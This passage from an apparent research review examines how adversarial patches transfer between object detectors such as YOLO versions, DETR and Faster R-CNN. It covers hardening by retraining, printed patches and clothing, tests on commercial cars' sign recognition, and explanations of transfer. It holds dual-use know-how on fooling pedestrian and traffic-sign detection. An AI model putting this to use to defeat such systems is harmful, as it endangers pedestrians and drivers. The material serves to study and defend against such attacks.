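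Detectors retrained on three new patches per round resisted that round's patches, but lost some of this resistance in later rounds. A third-round detector, for example, did worse against second-round patches than the second-round detector had. Bayer and colleagues suspect that three patches were too few to represent the variety of possible attacks. Keeping the earlier patches in the retraining prevented this loss. Even then, each hardened detector recovered only part of its performance against a new patch optimised on it.

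### Stronger patches from a hardened source

When the retraining left out earlier patches, second-round patches, made against the hardened YOLOv10b, were markedly more effective against unhardened detectors than first-round patches were. They might have been expected to be too specialised to transfer, since the unhardened detectors resemble the original YOLOv10b more than its hardened successor.

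This comparison probably favours the first round slightly. YOLOv9 has five size variants, YOLOv10 six, and YOLO11 and YOLO12 five each, which adds up to 21. The targets therefore seem to include the original YOLOv10b, the source of the first-round patches. The second-round patches still did better on average.

If retraining leaves out the earlier patches, new patches become less effective against the unhardened detectors after the second round. Bayer and colleagues suggest that repeated hardening makes the source detector's internal activations less like those of ordinary detectors. This could explain the decline, but not why second-round patches work better than first-round ones. If retraining includes the earlier patches, new patches tend to become more effective after the second round, though their effectiveness fluctuates from round to round.

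Bayer and colleagues also tried to find out why detectors hardened with three patches per round, including earlier ones, had a higher AP than those hardened with one. Either the detectors were more robust or the patches used to test them were weaker. They report that some of the later three-patch attacks left the unhardened detectors with a lower AP, and take this as a sign of weaker patches. But a lower AP means a stronger attack, so this result points towards more robust detectors.

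The figures for the 21 detectors are averages, so they don't show whether YOLO12 was affected as much as YOLOv9. The researchers caution that they optimised patches on INRIA photographs but trained and tested the detectors on COCO, and that the patches were larger during retraining than during optimisation. Other settings might have produced stronger patches. The tests covered only people, although the detectors had learned all 80 COCO classes. Because each patch takes hours to optimise, the researchers could not run enough rounds to see whether the results stabilise, and they think the outcome of later rounds can hardly be predicted with confidence.

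Hardening a detector may protect an operator's own system against known patches. However, the second-round result means that publishing the hardened weights may give patch-makers a better starting point for attacking other people's ordinary YOLO11 or YOLO12 networks.

### What an upgrade leaves out

In other hardening experiments, the benefit also depended on which attacks the retraining included. *DOEPatch* reports AP for its own three patches on two detectors and on three hardened versions of each. Hardening raised AP in all 18 combinations, by 10 to 62 points. Against one patch, the original detector scored 26.17% and its three hardened versions scored between 59.47% and 87.84%, presumably because they had trained on different patches.

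Yan and colleagues tested their patches on a Faster R-CNN hardened by PBCAT, a published general defence that trains the detector with small patches and faint perturbations of the whole image. They had made the patches using ordinary detectors, without adapting them to the defence. With PBCAT, Faster R-CNN's AP rose from 18.47% to 37.94% under its own patch, and from 15.38% to 24.73% under the patch with adjusted weights. The hardened detector still missed most of the people it could find without a patch.

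None of these results fully separates the effect of the patched images from the effect of retraining itself. Bayer and colleagues would have needed a copy of YOLOv10b retrained for just as long without patches to separate them. The 21 unhardened detectors are a partial substitute. They have different weights and often a different architecture, yet the patches still harmed them on average, so new weights alone are unlikely to explain all of the hardened detectors' resistance.

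The official weights for YOLOv9 to YOLO12 were all trained on COCO photographs, which contain practically no people wearing adversarial patches. Upgrading between these versions therefore does not add a training penalty for missing a person who wears one. Hardening adds this penalty by training the detector on images of patch wearers labelled "person". The penalty only covers patches similar to those in the training images.

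The resulting protection is stored in the weights, so an operator who replaces a hardened YOLOv10 with official YOLO26 weights loses it. The operator then has to harden the new detector too, using both the old patches and new ones optimised on YOLO26.

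## Printed patches and commercial systems

Most of the transfer results so far come from patches pasted into image files. In a working system, a camera alters the patch's appearance before the image reaches the detector, and the product's software then determines how the detections are used. Either step can cause a patch that would have transferred digitally to fail.

### Posters and clothing

Wu and colleagues printed ten of their patterns as posters and photographed them at 15 locations, from two distances and with the poster at two heights. Including control shots, they took 630 photographs. They ran all the detectors on the same photographs, so lighting and pose did not vary between detectors. They counted an attack as a full success if the detector drew no box on the person, and a partial success if the box covered less than half of the person.

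The patches that worked best in image files also tended to work best on paper, but printing weakened them more against some detectors than others. In image files, the YOLOv2 patch had harmed R50-FPN, the later of the two Faster R-CNN designs, slightly more than R50-FPN's own patch did, but in print R50-FPN was the most robust detector and its performance dropped only slightly. The most vulnerable was FCOS, an anchor-free detector that Wu and colleagues never used as a source.

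The group then printed patterns on clothes and took 360 photographs at ten locations. Sweatshirts with YOLOv2 patterns fully hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time but transferred poorly to other detectors. FCOS resisted the clothes well, although the posters had easily fooled it. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because printed shirts look more like the clothing in its training images than posters do. Each garment appears in only about 40 photographs, so the 50% success rate could easily be off by 15 percentage points. AP fell further than expected from the success rates, because the detectors often drew several partial boxes on a wearer they had still found.

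Wu and colleagues chart success rates by detector, but they did not choose every detector's threshold the same way, which complicates the comparison. They set YOLOv2's threshold at a raw score of zero and tuned the others for the best balance of precision and recall on COCO.

The YOLOv2 poster performed poorly when held upside down, so its effect depended on more than its colours or busy texture. A poster optimised on INRIA photographs instead of COCO ones was very successful on YOLOv2 but transferred less well to other detectors, which suggests that the images used to train a patch also affect its transfer.

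Wu and colleagues investigated why printed patches were weaker by making "paper dolls", printed photographs of people on which they laid small printed patches. This removed the effects of fabric and changing outdoor light, but the patches did only slightly better than the posters. The researchers conclude that most of the loss comes from the imaging process, including pixelation, compression and the camera's own corrections. If they are right, a new camera could change a patch's effect even if the detector stays the same.

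A pattern does not always weaken when printed. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) reports success rates against YOLOv2 of 86.56% in image files, 77% for a moving wearer and, in the best case, 100% for a stationary one.

Cao and colleagues used a phone to film a pedestrian from a car moving at about 7 km/h. The detector found the pedestrian with confidence above 0.9 when they carried blank paper but missed them when they carried a printed patch. The researchers caution that they could not fully match the conditions of the two recordings, and it is unclear whether the patch would work at normal driving speed. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* also reports success in physical tests.

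### Light and angle

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh measured how the surroundings affect a printed patch. They set up a bottle, a cup, a tennis racket and a few other objects indoors, under a lamp with adjustable colour, and compared a printed patch with a digital copy inserted into photos of the same scene. They made one patch for YOLOv3 and another for YOLOv5, but reported results only for the YOLOv3 patch, which sits beside the objects instead of on them.

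| Condition | Printed patch | Digital patch |
|---|---|---|
| Bright light, fixed exposure | No effect once the image overexposes | Little change |
| Coloured light, one example | mAP of 0.40 | mAP of 0.14 |
| Range of colours | Fails in part of the blue-to-violet range | Slight disturbances only |
| Tilt of up to about 40° away from the camera | Still works | Still works, more strongly |
| Larger patch | Stronger | Stronger still |

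The digital test greatly overstated the patch's effect under coloured light. Schack and colleagues trained a small neural network to find the digital colour changes that best matched the real lamp, but the gap between the digital and real results remained. They had deliberately fixed the camera's exposure, and a camera that adjusts its exposure automatically might not overexpose the patch in the same way.

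Schack and colleagues state that the two patches are "not transferable", but they report no test of either patch on the other detector, so their results don't establish whether a patch still works after a change from YOLOv3 to YOLOv5. Their results do show how differences in lighting could distort an upgrade test. If an operator tested a patch on the old detector in the morning and on the new one in bright afternoon sun, overexposure could make the new detector look resistant. Running both detectors on the same recordings, as Wu and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

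### Newer detectors in a simulator

*PADetBench* controls these conditions by rendering them in a driving simulator. Its main test uses 7,200 images per attack, with ten kinds of weather and a range of distances, viewpoints and places. The attacks include camouflage for whole cars as well as patches and clothing for people. The benchmark reuses patterns from earlier work, so it often tests newer detectors on patterns made for older ones.

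Most attacks on vehicles performed poorly against what the paper calls the latest detectors: RTMDet, EfficientNet and the YOLO series (YOLOv5 to YOLOv8 and YOLOX). Some still had success rates above 70%, measured as the proportional drop in recall. Attacks on people were weaker, with most below 20%. The paper attributes this to their use of flat patches, which work only under particular conditions, whereas the stronger vehicle attacks were optimised for three-dimensional objects.

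Release date is a poor guide to how well a detector resists old patterns, although these results give some support to the idea that newer detectors are safer. YOLOv5, from 2020, is in the resistant group, while the paper does not include DINO, from 2022, among the most robust transformers. Detectors with the best clean accuracy were not always the most robust either. The benchmark has no YOLO version older than YOLOv5 or newer than YOLOv8, so it can't show whether resistance rose steadily from one generation to the next.

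The attacks were less effective in the simulator than in the papers that introduced them. *PADetBench* offers two explanations, more robust detectors and more demanding conditions. Both changed at once, so the newer detectors may account for only part of the drop. The benchmark also did not optimise new patterns on each detector, so it did not test how well the detectors resist patterns optimised against them.

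### Thirty tests on four car models

Commercial products are harder to study because outsiders cannot inspect their detectors. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car's recognition system. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such results hold more widely.

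The researchers tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States, and did not disclose which result belonged to which car. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed limit signs, which gave five combinations of car and sign. For each one, the researchers tried three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, which use printed stickers to hide a sign from a detector. They generated each attack once against YOLOv5 and once against Faster R-CNN, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector.

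The tests took place on the empty roof of a car park, in similar sunlight and at 5 mph, with three runs per combination. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. With unaltered signs, all the cars passed every run.

Only two of the 30 combinations succeeded (6.67%). One used RP2 made on Faster R-CNN and the other used SIB made on YOLOv5, and both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. Neither attack worked on that car when made on the other source detector, and no attack hid a speed limit sign from any car.

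The original papers reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%, but they mostly measured it as a share of video frames, which is a more lenient test. The reported rates also did not predict which attack would work. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, and never succeeded on these cars, while RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, and succeeded once. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks because the code was not public. Their versions performed about as well as the originals on the source detectors, or better, so poor copies probably don't explain the failures.

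Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all sales of five brands, although the researchers tested one model each from four of them. Other models of the same brand may use different cameras or software, so the true share could be much smaller.

### Systems that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars keep detected signs in memory. They showed a sign to a parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still responded as if the sign were there, and they kept it in memory until they had passed its location. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, typically keeps an object for at most three seconds.

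With such a memory, a hiding attack has to work for the whole approach, because one brief detection is enough for the car to store the sign. Suppose the approach consists of m stretches of road, each just long enough for the car to register a sign, and the attack succeeds with probability x in each. In the simplest form of Wang and colleagues' model, the chances of success are

hiding a real sign: x^m

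making the car see a false sign: 1 − (1 − x)^m.

Remembering detected signs protects a system against missed signs but makes false ones more dangerous. An attack that hides the sign 80% of the time in each of five stretches has only a 33% chance of hiding it throughout. A false sign needs to fool the detector only once, so an attack that works 20% of the time in each stretch has a 67% chance of success.

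The researchers applied a fuller version of this model to printed stop signs that they filmed outdoors. The target detectors were YOLOv8, YOLOS, DETR, Mask R-CNN and two versions of Faster R-CNN. The table compares the average results with those from the tests on cars.

| Attack | Frames in which the sign was hidden | Success with memory modelled | Successful combinations on cars |
|---|---|---|---|
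| RP2 | 42.6% | 14.5% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 38.9% | 12.4% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 35.7% | 11.0% | 0 of 10 |

Printed attacks can therefore transfer to a mixed group of newer and older detectors, at least in single frames. The figures are averages, so they don't show how YOLOv8 compared with the older Faster R-CNN, and the test had no occlusion control.

Memory also weakened the attacks on their own source detectors. The success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6% for RP2, from 47.5% to 5.2% for FTE, and from 87.1% to 45.1% for SIB. RP2 and FTE each almost always failed within a certain range of distances, and in this model one such range makes the whole attack fail.

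The model may overestimate the protection because it multiplies the probabilities as if the stretches were independent. Suppose an attack hides the sign throughout half of all drives and never hides it on the others. Its success rate is 50% in every stretch, so the formula gives about a 3% chance that it hides the sign in all five stretches, but the car would miss the sign on half of the drives. The tests on cars offer some evidence of this kind of dependence, since every combination either succeeded in all three runs or failed in all three.

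Memory only partly explains the cars' resistance. The one car without a long memory resisted all six attacks on it, while the car that missed the stop sign had one. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential factor and say they cannot determine why one car was so vulnerable.

The effect may be smaller for pedestrians. A car can store the position of a stop sign because the sign stays still, but a pedestrian moves, so a stored position would soon be wrong. Ordinary tracking could still bridge a short gap in detection.

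### Before and after an update

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a commercial camera or vehicle before and after a software update. The nearest comparison is older and involves a change of hardware. Researchers at the security company McAfee altered a 35 mph sign so that the Mobileye cameras in two 2016 Tesla models read it as 85 mph, and cruise control began to accelerate the cars (Fortune, 2020). McAfee also tested a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's then-latest camera, which did not appear to be vulnerable, "though our testing was very limited".

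McAfee's test is weak evidence that an upgrade removes a vulnerability to adversarial patches. The attack first used stickers optimised on McAfee's own sign classifier, but a much simpler alteration worked as well, so the old camera may have had trouble reading an altered digit even without an optimised pattern. Mobileye responded that a person could have misread the sign too, according to TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*. The attack also made the camera misread the sign rather than miss it, and the newer vehicle may have differed in its camera, chip and training data as well as its detector.

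Unlike a test on image files, a test on a complete product can show whether the driver gets the right information under the tested conditions, but it cannot show which part of the product is responsible for the result. For example, an update might add a memory for signs without changing the detector. The car would then display a stop sign that it used to miss, but its detector would be as easy to fool as before, and attacks using false signs would be more likely to succeed.

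The manufacturer could separate these causes by recording the camera's images on one drive and running the old and new detectors on them, with and without the memory. An outside tester can only repeat the same drives before and after the update, with the same printed signs and in similar light. That would show whether the outcome changed but could miss a partial improvement. If a car already displayed the sign correctly despite the attack, its driver would see no difference after an update that halved the share of frames in which the attack hid the sign.

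## Why patches transfer, and why they sometimes do not

Evidence on why patches transfer comes from digital experiments, because a test on a finished car cannot show what happened inside its detector. Many of these experiments used attacks that slightly change the whole image, so explanations based on them may not apply to patches.

### Shared features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced transfer to the training data. In their account, a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

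E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is also robust if it stays useful after an adversary makes the worst change δ from a permitted set Δ:

E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not. Two networks trained on similar data therefore tend to rely on similar non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses those features in one network should reverse them in the other.

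To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it to another class, then relabelled the image with that class. Almost every image now looked mislabelled to a person. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on unaltered ones.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Restricted ImageNet |
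|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the most striking because the visible content in those images consistently pointed to the wrong answer, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes.

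Ilyas and colleagues then made such a training set with a ResNet-50 classifier and trained five other architectures on it. ResNet-50's adversarial images most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from this set. This result matches the theory's prediction, though five architectures is a small sample. Ilyas and colleagues also cite Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that did not transfer and found that a network could not learn to classify well from them. Some adversarial perturbations therefore do not depend on shared features, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes exist.

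The definition of robustness can include patches, since Δ could allow any pixel values within a confined region, but the experiments did not use such a set. A person's outline may be robust to faint noise and still fail as a feature when a patch covers half of it, so patches may exploit features that would count as robust in these experiments.

If the theory holds for detectors, attacks should transfer better between detectors that share training data, as they did in the ship study. But shared data cannot explain the differences Bayer and colleagues found in their 2024 comparison, because all 28 networks were trained on COCO. Patches from the large YOLOv10 networks still transferred well, while those from YOLO-NAS transferred poorly. The architecture must affect either what a network learns from the photographs or how well an optimiser can exploit it.

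### The backbone

Two detectors with the same backbone may share features even if their heads have little in common. Ding, Chen and colleagues used this idea in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion* to develop OSFD, which distorts backbone features directly. OSFD is the strongest attack in the benchmark by Winter and colleagues.

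Ding and colleagues' results for TOG are better evidence on the role of the backbone, because TOG uses the detector's ordinary training loss and does not single out the backbone. They ran it on 2,000 photographs from VOC 2012, with two standard additions that improve transfer. The table gives the proportional drop in mAP, calculated from their figures. VFNet and YOLOF are one-stage convolutional detectors outside the numbered YOLO series.

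| Target | Backbone | TOG from YOLOv3 (Darknet-53) | TOG from VFNet (ResNet-50) | TOG from Mask R-CNN (Swin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 41% | 93% | 83% |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 45% | 82% | 83% |
| YOLOF | ResNet-50 | 44% | 78% | 81% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 40% | 73% | 78% |
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 99% (white-box) | 46% | 75% |
| YOLOX | CSPDarknet | 45% | 44% | 76% |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin | 32% | 43% | 100% (white-box) |

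The attack from VFNet removed 78% to 93% of mAP from the three other detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone, but only 43% to 46% from YOLOv3, YOLOX and Mask R-CNN. When the attack came from YOLOv3, the ResNet-50 detectors lost no more than YOLOX, so they were not simply fragile. DETR lost the most to VFNet's attack, although its transformer head is the least like VFNet's.

Detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone often start from the same public ImageNet weights, so this comparison may confound the effect of a shared design with that of inherited weights. Training two of these detectors from different starting weights would separate the two effects.

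If patches behave like TOG in this respect, an upgrade that keeps the backbone and replaces the head should protect less than one that replaces the backbone. YOLOv5u, which puts a YOLOv8 head on the YOLOv5 backbone, would be a good test case.

### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a way to measure how similar two networks are from an attacker's point of view. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the image, and s the gradient of the source's loss. For a small change δ, the target's loss is approximately a linear function:

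loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + δ · g.

The attacker knows s but not g. With a step of total length e, the best choice available is to move along the source gradient:

δ = e · s / |s|.

Putting this step into the first formula gives the change in the target's loss:

change ≈ e · (s · g) / |s| = e · |g| · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker has s = g, so the cosine is 1 and the change is e · |g|.

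Suppose the step has length 0.5, the target's gradient has length 2 and the cosine is 0.3. The transferred attack raises the loss by 0.5 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.3, whereas a white-box attack raises it by 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. The transfer ratio, measured in loss, is therefore 0.3, the same as the cosine. Patch-makers usually lower a score instead of raising a loss, which reverses the sign of both changes but leaves the ratio the same.

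In the formula, the harm a transferred attack does depends on the length of the target's gradient, which measures how easily any attack harms the target, and on the cosine, which measures how much of that weakness a particular source can exploit. If a second target had a gradient of length 5 and a cosine of only 0.2, its loss would rise by 0.5, more than the first target's, although its transfer ratio would be lower. An operator who sees a patch do less harm after an upgrade can't tell from that alone whether the gradient length or the cosine has changed.

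Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on classifiers of handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. Attacks transferred better when the source's gradients aligned well with the target's.

The most direct evidence for detectors comes from a 2026 study of car camouflage by Liu and colleagues. Under identical settings, camouflage optimised on Swin-T alone transferred better to convolutional detectors than camouflage optimised on YOLOv3 alone, although YOLOv3 is convolutional. They attribute this to Swin-T's gradients, which had a higher cosine similarity than YOLOv3's to the gradients of the other convolutional detectors in their pool.

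Ding and colleagues found a similar pattern. TOG from the Swin-based Mask R-CNN reduced YOLOX's mAP by 76%, while TOG from YOLOv3 reduced it by 45%, even though YOLOX and YOLOv3 both have Darknet-family backbones. Two groups using different attacks therefore found a Swin network to be a better source than YOLOv3. However, Ding and colleagues did not compare gradients, so Swin may be the better source for another reason. Comparing cosine and transfer across every pair in a large pool of detectors would be a stronger test than comparing two sources.

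### Why a patch strains the formula

The formula describes one small step, but a patch is the result of many steps. Bayer and colleagues started each patch from random noise and optimised it for 100 epochs, so a pixel could go all the way from black to white. The total change in the target's loss is closer to a sum over the steps:

total change ≈ Σ e(t) · |g(t)| · cos θ(t).

Both the gradient's length and the angle can change at every step t. The gradients of two detectors may favour the same broad shapes at first and diverge later, when the optimisation turns to finer details of the source. A cosine measured on clean images may therefore be a poor guide to the angle at those later steps. Demontis and colleagues note that the linear approximation can hold for large changes if the network's response has little curvature, but this is not guaranteed for a deep detector.

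A transferred patch can beat a white-box patch, even though the formula implies that it cannot, since a cosine never exceeds 1. On YOLO-NAS, patches trained on most of the other detectors beat the patch trained on YOLO-NAS itself. This happens because taking the steepest direction at each step does not necessarily lead to the best finished patch.

Having to work on many images may help a patch transfer. In an invented example, each detector's gradient on one photograph has a part of length 1 that recurs in every photograph and a part of length 3 specific to that photograph. The two detectors' recurring parts have a cosine of 0.8 and their photograph-specific parts are unrelated, so the cosine between the full gradients is 0.8 / (1 + 9) = 0.08. Averaging over 100 photographs leaves the recurring part unchanged but shrinks the photograph-specific part to about 0.3, because unrelated contributions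 mostly cancel. The cosine rises to 0.8 / (1 + 0.09) = 0.73.

With these numbers, a patch optimised on 100 photographs would transfer far better between the same two detectors than a perturbation computed for one photograph. The recurring part may be much smaller in real detectors.

Averaging over random positions, sizes and colours during optimisation may also help by making the patch less likely to end in a narrow optimum. Demontis and colleagues argue that attacks transfer poorly when the source's loss is irregular, with many narrow optima that shift when the network trains on other data. An attack that ends in such an optimum can fail even on a retrained copy of its source. One patch by Pavlitskaya and colleagues lost most of its effect when moved by one pixel, so it seems to have ended in a very narrow optimum.

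### Better sources

Bayer and colleagues found that patches optimised on larger networks usually transferred better than patches optimised on smaller networks of the same group. This may be because larger networks learn more general patterns, which a patch optimised on them has to defeat.

Lian and colleagues make a related conjecture about the contextual background patch they trained on YOLOv2. They compare optimising a patch to training a network, with pixels in place of weights, and suggest that a patch trained on a weak detector may learn enough to fool that detector but not a stronger one.

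Their own printed tests don't fit this well. They also tried APPA, an older method, with patches placed on the aircraft. The table gives the average confidence of the 17 detectors other than YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5n.

| APPA patch | Average confidence on 17 other detectors | Confidence on the source, without and with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | – |
| YOLOv2 | 0.59 | 0.862 to 0.038 |
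| YOLOv5n | 0.70 | 0.816 to 0.704 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.78 | 0.897 to 0.851 |

With this method, YOLOv2 was the best source of the three detectors. Patches from the two newer detectors barely worked on the detectors they came from, so they had little effect to transfer. But a strong white-box result does not guarantee transfer. The contextual background patch from YOLOv2 reduced YOLOv2's confidence to zero but hardly affected later YOLO versions.

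SSD also fits the conjecture poorly. It dates from 2016, like YOLOv2, but its contextual background patch lowered the average confidence of the 19 other detectors from 0.91 to 0.09. Age therefore does not make a source poor. The conjecture could still hold for accuracy, which average confidence does not measure.

High accuracy does not guarantee a good source. The modern detectors YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR were among the worst sources in the 2024 comparison. In the TOG tests by Ding and colleagues, YOLOv3 had the lowest clean mAP of the four sources and transferred worst, as the conjecture predicts. But VFNet had the highest clean mAP and still transferred less well than Faster R-CNN. Attacks made on VFNet left the other detectors with a mean mAP of 0.215, compared with 0.130 for attacks made on Faster R-CNN.

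Demontis and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about size. They found that less complex models usually make better sources because their loss is smoother, and they count the number of neurons as one factor in complexity. Taken at face value, this implies that YOLOv8-n should be a better source than YOLOv8-x, but Bayer and colleagues found that the smallest YOLOv8 networks were among the worst sources.

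The conflict may be less serious than it looks, because Demontis and colleagues did not vary the size of their neural networks in the digit tests. They kept the same two layers of 50 neurons and varied complexity through weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A large detector could have a smoother loss than a small one, and retraining both several times would show whether it does.

### Patches that look alike

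If a patch depends on its source, patches from the same source should resemble one another even when they start from different noise. Bayer and colleagues tested this on their 280 patches. They ran each patch through Inceptionv3, an image classifier, and took the features from its last convolutional layer, because comparing pixels directly would miss a shape that appears in different places in two patches. They then used t-SNE to arrange the patches on a plane so that similar ones lie close together.

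The patches clustered by source network and by architecture. Almost all the YOLOv7 patches, for example, lay in one part of the plane. Chance alone would not produce this, so something about the source network, or the way the group attacked it, leads different random starts to similar patterns.

YOLOv7 was the only group whose patches minimised objectness, so its cluster could reflect the loss as much as the network. Differences among the groups that shared the class-score loss are better evidence of the network's influence.

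Bayer and colleagues also observed that patches far from the centre of the plot, mainly those from RT-DETR and YOLOv8-s, did less harm. This is harder to interpret because t-SNE keeps close neighbours together but can distort longer distances, so a patch far from the centre is not necessarily unusual.

They also compared colours to see whether patches from a small YOLOv8 network stood out. With fully dark and fully bright values excluded, the mean red, green and blue levels were 100 to 103 for that network's patches and 97 to 99 for all 280 patches, on a scale of 0 to 255. Hue and saturation differed visibly, but average brightness does not explain why the small network's patches were weak.

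Two patches can harm the same detector without looking alike. Lian and colleagues noticed that their patches from different sizes of YOLOv5 had similar patterns, while patches from detectors with other structures varied greatly. In the printed tests, SSD's patch left YOLOv5s, m and l with confidences of 0.271, 0.343 and 0.251. YOLOv5n's patch left them with 0.206, 0.391 and 0.198, so its resemblance to their own patches gave it no consistent advantage.

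### Different heads and losses

A patch made to lower objectness can still harm a detector that has no objectness score, because it disturbs features that any head uses. If a patch can change some of these features much more easily than others, the patches that work against two quite different heads may even be similar.

In an invented example, two detector heads share a backbone with two features, and a patch changes the first feature ten times as easily as the second. One head computes its score with weights (1, 1) and the other with weights (1, −1), so the cosine between their weight vectors is 0. If each feature responds to its own pixel, the gradients at the pixels are (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98. The gradients nearly align because the shared backbone is much more sensitive in the first feature, which both heads weight equally.

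DETR's large performance loss under VFNet's attack is consistent with this. So is the harm YOLOv7 patches did to YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR, neither of which has an objectness score.

Liu and colleagues tested a bigger mismatch by applying camouflage optimised on two detectors, Swin-T and YOLOv3, to semantic segmentation networks, which classify every pixel instead of drawing boxes. They then replaced YOLOv3 with KNet, a segmentation network, and optimised the camouflage again. The figures show the overlap (IoU) between the predicted and true car regions for two networks that were never used to optimise the camouflage.

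| Camouflage optimised on | MaskFormer | SAN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 84.4% |
| Swin-T and YOLOv3 | 54.7% | 80.4% |
| Swin-T and KNet | 27.1% | 63.2% |

Camouflage optimised only against detectors degraded MaskFormer's performance considerably but SAN's very little. Adding KNet, a source model with the same kind of output as these two, made the camouflage much more effective against both. A mismatch in outputs therefore seems to weaken transfer but not prevent it, although KNet may also differ from YOLOv3 in ways unrelated to its output. The test did not include a car with an unoptimised pattern, so some of the degradation may be due to unusual paintwork in general.

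An attack can avoid the head by targeting only the backbone's features. Ding and colleagues found that this greatly improved transfer for whole-image perturbations. They compared OSFD, their feature attack, with TOG, which attacks through the head. Both attacks used the same standard additions and were crafted on YOLOv3. Mean mAP across the seven other detectors was 0.150 under OSFD and 0.373 under TOG. Both attacks reduced YOLOv3's own mAP almost to zero, so they differed mainly in transfer, probably because TOG had partly adapted to YOLOv3's head.

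Liu and colleagues found that attacking the detector's output still helped for camouflage. When they dropped the loss term that lowers detection scores and kept the one that disrupts features, the success rate fell from 82% to 42% on left-out convolutional detectors and from 80% to 47% on left-out transformers. It also fell from 77% to 41% on the source detectors, so the attack became weaker everywhere. The two studies used different feature losses, which may explain the disagreement.

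YOLOv10 allows a cleaner test because its two heads use the same features. A researcher could optimise a patch on the one-to-many head alone and test it on the one-to-one head of the same network. Any drop in effectiveness would come from the head, since the backbone and its weights would be identical. The patches by Bayer and colleagues cannot show this because their loss targeted both heads at once.

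### Harm from any patch

Some of the harm that appears to transfer comes from occlusion, which does not depend on the source detector. Occlusion does not explain all of it, because optimised patches can still transfer well after subtracting the harm from a plain patch, as Zhu and colleagues' patch did on SSD. But occlusion can cause most of the harm when a patch is large or the target detector is sensitive to occlusion, as with the tiled patterns on Quaranta's drones.

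The colour of a plain patch can also matter. All 28 networks tested by Bayer and colleagues seemed sensitive to mid-grey. Training software uses this kind of grey to fill gaps between photographs and to pad images to the network's input size. A detector trained on many images with empty grey areas may have learned to treat grey as a sign that no object is there.

Bayer and colleagues offer this link to training only as a hypothesis for future research. If it is correct, a detector trained with green padding should be sensitive to green instead of grey. A simpler possibility is that mid-grey hides the edges of a body without adding strong edges of its own, because it is never very far in brightness from whatever surrounds it. In that case, a detector trained with green padding would still be sensitive to grey.

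If the padding hypothesis is right, the training software could pass the weakness from one generation to the next even if the architecture changes. But padding probably explains little of the effect of optimised patches. Their colours were spread widely, with many values at the extremes of 0 and 255, so the optimiser did not simply produce a grey square.

### How well supported each explanation is

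The order below gives most weight to experiments that used patches, had a control and changed only one thing.

| Rank | Explanation | Best support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Occlusion | Grey, white and noise patches on many detectors | Explains only part of the harm |
| 2 | Shared features, especially from similar backbones | TOG transfers best between ResNet detectors | Whole-image attacks; possible shared starting weights |
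| 3 | Gradient alignment | Derivation, and tests on classifiers | Little evidence for detectors; assumes small steps |
| 4 | Stronger sources | Larger networks usually gave better patches | SSD, YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR don't fit |
| 5 | Different heads and losses | OSFD transfers better than TOG | Patches often work across different heads |
| 6 | Grey padding | All 28 networks seemed sensitive to mid-grey | No test of the cause |

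Shared features and gradient alignment are largely compatible explanations for transfer. If two detectors respond to the same features, their gradients will tend to point in similar directions, and the cosine between the gradients measures this similarity. Alignment ranks below shared features because a cosine measured before optimisation may not predict how a finished patch will transfer.

The order of the third, fourth and fifth explanations is uncertain. A study that measured gradients throughout patch optimisation on retrained copies of several detectors could easily change it.
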